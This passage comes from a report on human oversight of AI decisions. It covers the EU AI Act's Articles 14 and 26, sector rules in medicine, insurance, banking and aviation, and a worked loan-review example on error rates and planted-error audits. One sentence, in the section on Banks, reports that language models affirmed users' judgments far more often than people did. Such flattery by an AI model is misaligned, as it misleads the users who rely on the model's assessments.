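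This duty applies whether or not a person was meaningfully involved, so it could cover decisions that the data protection rules miss. However, it is fairly weak. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* treats it as part of the general rule that public decisions must be rational. Judges usually let officials decide how much to inquire, unless no reasonable official would have stopped inquiring at that point. Even a claimant who wins may get only a fresh decision, which could be the same as the first.

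Equality law may be stricter. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition in public places. The force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. Officers looked at each match before acting on it, but the court held that this did not satisfy the force's equality duty.

### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

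The AI Act covers both the design and the use of AI systems. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, welfare, policing and medicine. The provider is the company that develops the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context (paragraph 3). The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

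Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table pairs each item with some of the evidence from earlier sections.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | Few people reported unprompted that a heart-sound AI was failing |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but did not improve overall accuracy |
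| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Explanations of beer reviews increased agreement with right and wrong advice alike |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or override it | Most bail judges in one US city did worse than the algorithm, but about six did better |
| 4(e) | Stop the system safely | Little direct evidence |

Unusually for a law, clause 4(b) names a psychological tendency. But it mentions only relying too much on the AI, whereas the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI's evidence too little weight. Warning such doctors about automation bias could make them reject even more good advice. People who are aware of a bias also may not be able to resist it.

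The stop button in clause 4(e) is most useful when a fault affects many cases or a machine could injure someone. It does not help a caseworker find one wrong score in a hundred.

Paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", but the article doesn't set how many errors an overseer must catch or require the provider to test this with real users. A provider could try to satisfy paragraph 4 with a training manual, a warning and an override button. A regulator could reasonably argue that a system fails paragraph 1 if trained users seldom notice its mistakes.

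### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose each reviewer would wrongly confirm half of the software's false matches. If their errors were independent, both would confirm only a quarter of them. But two people looking at the same lookalike will often make the same mistake, and in the worst case the second reviewer would catch nothing that the first had missed. The rule can also cause more true matches to be missed. If each reviewer recognises 90 per cent of true matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 81 per cent. That loss may be worth accepting where a false match could lead to an arrest.

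The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can do great harm. It is also unclear whether "separately" means that reviewers must judge the images without knowing the software's answer. Judging them that way might make the reviewers' errors more independent.

### What deployers must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. They remain free to organise their own staff.

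In *AI's human in the loop means you*, an opinion article on the technology site TNW, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly who this person is. The law does make the deployer responsible for choosing someone suitable, but it does not limit how many cases that person may handle in a day. McClune cites a report that OpenAI contractors paid to grade AI answers lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A large workload might lead people who oversee decisions to hand their work to AI too.

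Deployers must also monitor the system themselves. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. Schlicker and colleagues recommended similar monitoring after the heart-sound experiment.

They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months would be far too short to judge mammography software, because some missed cancers appear only two years later. The logs may leave out the person's unaided first judgment, which researchers need in order to check the correction conditions described earlier.

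Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. In areas such as hiring and welfare, deployers must also tell people that such a system is being used in decisions about them, even if it only assists a human. This duty applies more widely than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only solely automated decisions.

Article 26 also contains a rule of the older kind. Police may not rely solely on software that searches recorded images for a person's face when making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

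### When the EU duties apply

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

| System | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit, welfare and policing | 2 December 2027 |
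| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for older systems could last indefinitely. If a company sells the first copy of its hiring software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting the new requirements. But software changes often, so how long the exemption lasts may depend on which updates count as significant.

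The rules for products may also become looser. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where Article 14 can be limited because other EU product law already gives equal or better protection. It cannot use this power to limit the deployer's duties in Article 26. Until the new dates arrive, Article 22 of the GDPR remains in force.

### Whether oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable

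Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people cannot perform the oversight that the policies require. As a result, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because everyone can assume that a human will catch the mistakes.

Green discusses the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced with the help of a commercial risk score. The company that sold the score kept its formula secret. In 2016, the state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores as long as they did not determine the sentence, and required warnings about their limitations. The court thus relied on judges to give the right weight to a score they could not check.

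Green also discusses Detroit, where police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial recognition software matched his driving licence photo to footage of a shop theft. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The investigation was poor, but a rule that a person must check every match makes it easier for an agency to blame that person and keep the software.

The evidence only partly supports the claim that people cannot provide the oversight these rules require. The Pennsylvania screeners and the Dane County judge both improved on the software in some respects, so oversight is better described as unreliable than as impossible.

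Green's argument about legitimacy rests mostly on individual cases, so it is hard to know how often oversight rules help keep a bad system in use. The survey of job seekers makes the argument plausible, because it suggests that an organisation could make a poor system much more popular by adding a person who corrects none of its errors.

Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the plan and approve or reject it before the agency adopts it. This process could have exposed a flaw like Robodebt's averaging rule. However, agencies seldom have the required evidence before they start, and the public may approve a plan for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

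### Reasons for oversight other than accuracy

Defenders of oversight reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. Someone who has lost a benefit needs a person who can listen, understand that the records are wrong and change the decision. A person can also give reasons and answer for the result. On this view, human involvement could be worthwhile even if it made decisions slightly less accurate on average.

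This is a good argument for some human roles but not all. People who contest a decision need someone with the power to reverse it, but that person need not be involved until after the decision. Someone can be held responsible only if they had real control over the result. An employee who approves hundreds of outputs a day without time to read them serves neither purpose.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that oversight is unreliable but argues that the law focuses too narrowly on one person and one system. In Banks's view, a professional's ability to oversee AI depends on relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people affected by the decisions. For example, a caseworker may learn from another caseworker that a score is misleading, and only the developer may be able to correct it.

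Banks worries that AI will weaken relationships between colleagues. A risk score that seems certain may discourage people from asking one another for advice. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred the models that affirmed them. Professionals who get used to such agreement may become less willing to accept criticism.

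Banks does not test whether better relationships would lead to better oversight. The Kenyan clinics offer some support for that idea, since coaching there seemed to help clinicians act on warnings. This reply also overlaps with Green's position, because Banks and Green both want to change the institution around the reviewer instead of asking the reviewer to be more careful.

### The moral crumple zone

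Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human in a complex automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut the flow of cooling water, and much of the early blame fell on them. Their mistakes were serious, but the design of the control room had made them much more likely.

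In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. They lost control, and the crash killed everyone on board. As Bainbridge had warned, automation had left them with little practice at the task they had to take over.

Decisions about people can produce the same mismatch between blame and control. If the allegation about UnitedHealth's 1 per cent target is true, an employee who signed a denial could take the blame for a decision they had little power to change. Radiologists have more control than that employee, but the mock jurors' reactions suggest radiologists can face a similar problem.

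A reviewer who had an hour, the full file and the power to refuse, but signed without reading, deserves some of the blame. Assigning blame therefore requires knowing what the reviewer could actually have done. Article 26 may help, because it obliges the deployer to give overseers authority and support. A regulator could hold an employer to account for allowing only 30 seconds per file. However, Article 26 does not settle whether the reviewer must also pay damages or face discipline.

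## Specifying and testing a hybrid system in a regulated sector

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight in many fields but leaves most of the details to the companies that build and use each system. Sector regulators have written their own texts, which set out quite different roles for people.

| Sector | The person's part | Force of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Medical software (US) | A clinician can check the basis of a recommendation, or else the software remains a regulated device | Non-binding guidance on a law |
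| Health insurance (California) | A licensed professional decides whether care is medically necessary | Law |
| Banking (US) | Experts test and challenge the model, with no set role in individual decisions | Guidance that regulators do not enforce |
| Aviation (EU) | Depends on how much authority the AI has | Guidance, with further specifications proposed |

### Medical software and the right to check

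The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms and test results, and support a professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

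Mammography software fails the first criterion, so it remains a device no matter how well it explains its results. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for a program that only turns a radiologist's own findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software needs, how they built it and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should point out missing or unexpected data. Software for urgent decisions can't meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review this information. For example, a program that predicts whether a patient will have a heart problem in the next 24 hours remains a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes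 that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical.

The exemption in effect lets the clinician's check replace the regulator's, which is reasonable only if clinicians do check and can spot mistakes. The FDA says that developers may sometimes need usability testing, but it does not ask them to measure how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch. Much of the recommended information describes the software in general, so a doctor can know that a program did well in studies and still have no way to tell that it is wrong about a particular patient.

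### Health insurers and denials of care

California gives the human reviewer a larger role. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), an insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, can decide what is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. If the insurer refuses the care, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible.

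Insurers must also periodically review the software's performance and outcomes and open the software to inspection, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025). The law sets a maximum time for decisions, normally five business days, but no minimum time for the professional's review.

Seven states passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) finds that the state laws it reviewed share the principle that an insurer can't use AI as the sole basis for denying care. This test is weaker than California's and, like the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR, could allow token human involvement.

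The states differ in how far they close that gap. Iowa lets AI do the initial review but requires a qualified person to make any denial, the National Law Review reports. In Arizona, an insurer's medical director must review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement, according to the American Medical Association. Washington requires annual reports on denials made with AI's help, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*. Such reports could show a sudden rise in denials but not whether the denials were right.

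These laws restrict denials more than approvals, which reflects a judgement that wrongly refusing care is worse than wrongly paying for it.

### Banks and the people who challenge a model

In April 2026, US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. Under the new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), people mainly oversee the model rather than each decision. Banks should compare the model's outputs with what later happened, watch for declining performance and have experts challenge the model. Those experts need enough knowledge to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.

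The guidance does not specify a role for loan officers, so a bank could follow it whether a person approves every loan or none. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

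The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so it would probably not cover a bank's use of an averaging rule like Robodebt's.

A bank also can't fully compare a credit model's predictions with outcomes, because it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. This is known as the selective labels problem.

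### Levels of authority in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies systems by how much authority the AI has. The levels below come from EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*.

| Level | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | The AI provides information or suggestions, and the person decides and acts |
| 2A | The AI can decide and act on tasks agreed in advance, and the person can override it at any time |
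| 2B | As in 2A, but the person and the AI can reassign tasks as they work |
| 3A | The AI decides and acts while a person monitors it remotely |
| 3B | The AI decides and acts without supervision |

In EASA's example of level 2B, the AI controls an aircraft's speed during descent, while the pilot controls its attitude and trim and does not touch the throttles. Each task belongs to only one of them at any moment, unlike in the usual arrangement, where the AI advises a person.

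A company seeking approval should document who will use the system, what training they need, who does each task and what happens when the AI performs badly. At first, EASA will not accept machine learning in the most safety-critical functions. EASA's guidance covers levels 1 and 2, and EASA (2026) consulted until August on a new edition that adds level 3. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act.

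Of the four regulators, EASA asks most directly whether people can do the job they are given. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, it warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions (EASA, 2026).

The same paper says that a tool may not need formal qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. As with the FDA's exemption, checking the software's outputs can reduce scrutiny of the software itself. Companies therefore have a reason to overstate how good the check is, which gives regulators a reason to ask for measurements.

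### Defining the decision and its error costs

In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for designing hybrid systems. Designers first define goals and limits, then divide the roles, decide when people should question the AI, set up shared records, and keep training and evaluating both the people and the AI. The framework draws on earlier research, much of it from laboratories, small deployments and prototypes, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not carry over to high-stakes work. It contains no numerical targets, so an organisation has to set its own for the decision it is making.

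A hypothetical bank uses AI to check whether the income stated on loan applications matches the applicants' payslips. A false flag delays an honest applicant, while a missed mismatch may lead the bank to lend to someone who can't repay. Before testing anything, the bank should decide how many false flags it would accept to avoid one missed mismatch.

It should also define the right answer, for example as the income the employer confirms. The bank can establish this for every applicant, including those it turns down.

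### Measuring the officer, the AI and the two together

To test for complementarity, the bank then needs to score loan officers alone, the AI alone, and officers with the AI on the same cases. If officers improve only by always following a more accurate AI, there is little reason to involve them, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, unless law or ethics requires it.

Suppose the bank checks 1,000 applications with employers and finds that officers alone make 50 errors. The AI alone flags 100 applications and makes 20 errors, 15 of them false flags and 5 missed mismatches. When officers review the AI's outputs, they catch 40 per cent of its errors but wrongly overturn 1 per cent of its correct outputs.

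An officer who leaves 99 per cent of correct outputs alone sounds careful. But there are 980 correct outputs and only 20 errors, so the officer corrects 8 errors and creates 9.8 new ones:

errors after review = 20 − 8 + 9.8 = 21.8

Review by the officers therefore gives slightly worse results than using the AI alone, although the officers do much better with the AI than without it. If the bank had left out the AI's own score, it would have seen only the improvement.

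### The break-even overturn rate

Let N be the number of cases, E the number of AI errors, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces errors only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes:

c × E > f × (N − E)

so the break-even rate is

f = c × E / (N − E) = 0.4 × 20 / 980 = 0.82%

This is the human correction condition from the correction theorem, written as a limit on the reviewer's mistakes. The limit depends heavily on how accurate the AI is. If the AI made 100 errors in 1,000 cases, the same officer could overturn up to 4.4 per cent of its correct outputs without adding more errors than they corrected.

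### Choosing the arrangement

The officer could instead review only the 100 applications the AI flagged, which contain 15 of its 20 errors. This leaves far fewer correct outputs for the officer to wrongly overturn. If the officer's two rates stay the same, the average results are as follows.

| Arrangement | False flags | Missed mismatches | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 15 | 5 | 20 |
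| Officer reviews everything | 17.95 | 3.85 | 21.8 |
| Officer reviews flagged applications only | 9 | 5.85 | 14.85 |

Reviewing only the flagged applications gives the fewest errors and takes a tenth of the readings. It resembles the rules for health insurers, which concentrate human review on denials. However, it also misses the most mismatches, because nobody checks the applications that the AI cleared and the officer sometimes dismisses a correct flag. Reviewing every application is better if a missed mismatch is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a false flag. To choose well between the two, the bank needs the weights it gave to each type of error at the start.

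Gonzalez and colleagues give a different example, in which AI scores loan applications and officers decide the borderline ones and communicate the decisions. They also suggest confidence thresholds below which the AI defers to a person, and a requirement that the person and the AI agree before any critical action. These ideas are worth testing, but a threshold helps only if the AI's confidence helps predict whether it is right, and if agreement is required, someone has to decide what happens when the person and the AI disagree.

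Gonzalez and colleagues also want people to make the final decision at critical points because only people can bear responsibility. If the bank involves officers for that reason, it should record accountability as the purpose and not assume that the officers also reduce errors.

### What the reviewer sees, how long they have and what they can do

The FDA's list, particularly the patient-specific part, is a useful starting point for deciding what to put on the reviewer's screen. For the bank, the equivalent would be the payslips, the figures the AI read from them and a warning about any missing page. An officer can compare these in a minute or two, and a general account of how the software works would not help with that.

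The time officers have for each application depends on staffing. If the bank pays for 20 hours of review per 1,000 applications, officers have 72 seconds for each application if they review all of them, or 12 minutes if they review only the 100 flagged ones. The extra time might raise the catch rate, though the bank would have to test this. A specification that states a reviewer's duties but not the time per case omits a factor that may determine whether the reviewer can perform them.

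Authority should be defined just as specifically. An officer might be allowed to overturn a flag without a supervisor's approval, ask the applicant for another document and report a suspected fault. Under the US bank guidance, people who challenge models should have expertise, independence and standing, and a person who reviews individual decisions needs much the same. Managers can take this authority away through targets, for example by penalising officers who disagree with the AI more often than their colleagues do.

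Gonzalez and colleagues add that the system should fail gracefully, for instance by returning to human-only work. The bank would then need enough officers who can still do the whole check themselves.

### Logging overturns and first judgements

For each application, the log should contain the AI's output, the model version, the officer's final decision, the time spent and any reason for overriding the AI. For at least a random sample of applications, officers should also record a first judgement before seeing the AI's output. Asking for this on every application would be a form of cognitive forcing and would slow the work down.

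With such a log, the bank can find out whether review beats the AI alone by investigating only the cases where an officer overturned the AI and counting how many overturns were right. Review and the AI alone give the same result in every other case. In the example with full review, officers overturn about 18 outputs per 1,000, of which 8 are right, or 45 per cent. If the two kinds of error matter equally, a share below half means that review adds errors.

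Small differences still take time to detect. To be reasonably sure that a rate of 45 per cent is really below half, the bank would have to investigate about 370 overturns, and it would need about 21,000 applications to accumulate that many.

Gonzalez and colleagues recommend holding "after-action reviews" of errors, covering what both the person and the AI did, and using the findings to adjust the model and the rules for human review. They also propose tracking workload balance and the error recovery rate alongside accuracy. For the bank, that rate would be the share of AI errors that officers correct.

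### Retesting when the model changes

Even an update that improves the AI can turn a helpful reviewer into a harmful one. Suppose a more careful officer catches 40 per cent of errors and wrongly overturns only 0.5 per cent of correct outputs.

| | AI alone | With the officer's review |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 errors | 16.9 errors |
| New model | 10 errors | 10.95 errors |

The officer worked the same way but had fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct outputs to overturn. The true result could be worse, because the errors that remain may be harder to spot. The bank should therefore repeat all three measurements, not only the test of the AI, after a significant update and when the applicants or the documents change. EASA's current guidance avoids part of this problem by covering only models that are frozen when it approves them.

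### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A log of overturns does not reveal the errors that officers missed. To measure the catch rate, the bank can plant known errors among the ordinary outputs and count how many the officers catch. The number needed for a margin of error d, with 95 per cent confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × c × (1 − c) / d²

The bank doesn't know c in advance, so it should assume the least favourable value, 50 per cent. For a margin of 10 percentage points, that gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 planted errors. To find 96 natural errors, the bank would have to check about 4,800 applications with employers.

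At 12 minutes each, 96 planted files take an officer about 19 hours. Testing ten officers individually would take 960 files and about 190 hours. Someone must also prepare believable files and withdraw them before they affect anyone. An insurer would have to be especially careful that a planted denial never reached a patient.

Even then, 96 planted errors are too few to show whether review helps in this example. If the measured catch rate is 40 per cent, the true rate could be from about 30 to 50 per cent, which puts the break-even overturn rate between 0.61 and 1.02 per cent. The officers' actual rate of 1 per cent lies within that range. A margin of error of 5 points would be narrow enough to show whether review helps if the bank knew the other figures exactly, but it would require about 384 planted errors. An audit of 96 is better suited to finding serious failures, such as an officer who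 signs everything and catches almost nothing.

### What planted errors miss

Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted test files. Suppose they recognise 30 per cent of them and catch the error in every one, but catch only 40 per cent of the errors in the rest. The audit's measured catch rate would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58 per cent, although the reviewers catch only 40 per cent of real errors.

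Adding 96 planted errors to 1,000 applications would also raise the share of wrong outputs from 2 per cent to nearly 11. Officers may then pay more attention than usual, or start overturning correct outputs because they expect planted errors. Spreading the errors over 9,600 applications would keep the share at about 3 per cent, but the audit would take much longer. Officers may also resent the surveillance.

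The choice of planted errors can also bias the result. Mistakes copied from the bank's records are ones that somebody noticed, so they are probably easier to catch than those nobody did. Rare errors may not appear at all. If one kind makes up 1 per cent of the AI's errors and the bank plants 96 errors at random, there is a 38 per cent chance that the audit includes none of that kind. The auditors could add rare errors deliberately, but only kinds they had thought of.

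Announced exercises may be more useful for rare errors that would do great harm. Gonzalez and colleagues recommend training people and AI together in simulations, as in air traffic management and emergency response. Because participants know that something will go wrong, a good result shows that they can handle the failure, but not that they would notice it during ordinary work.
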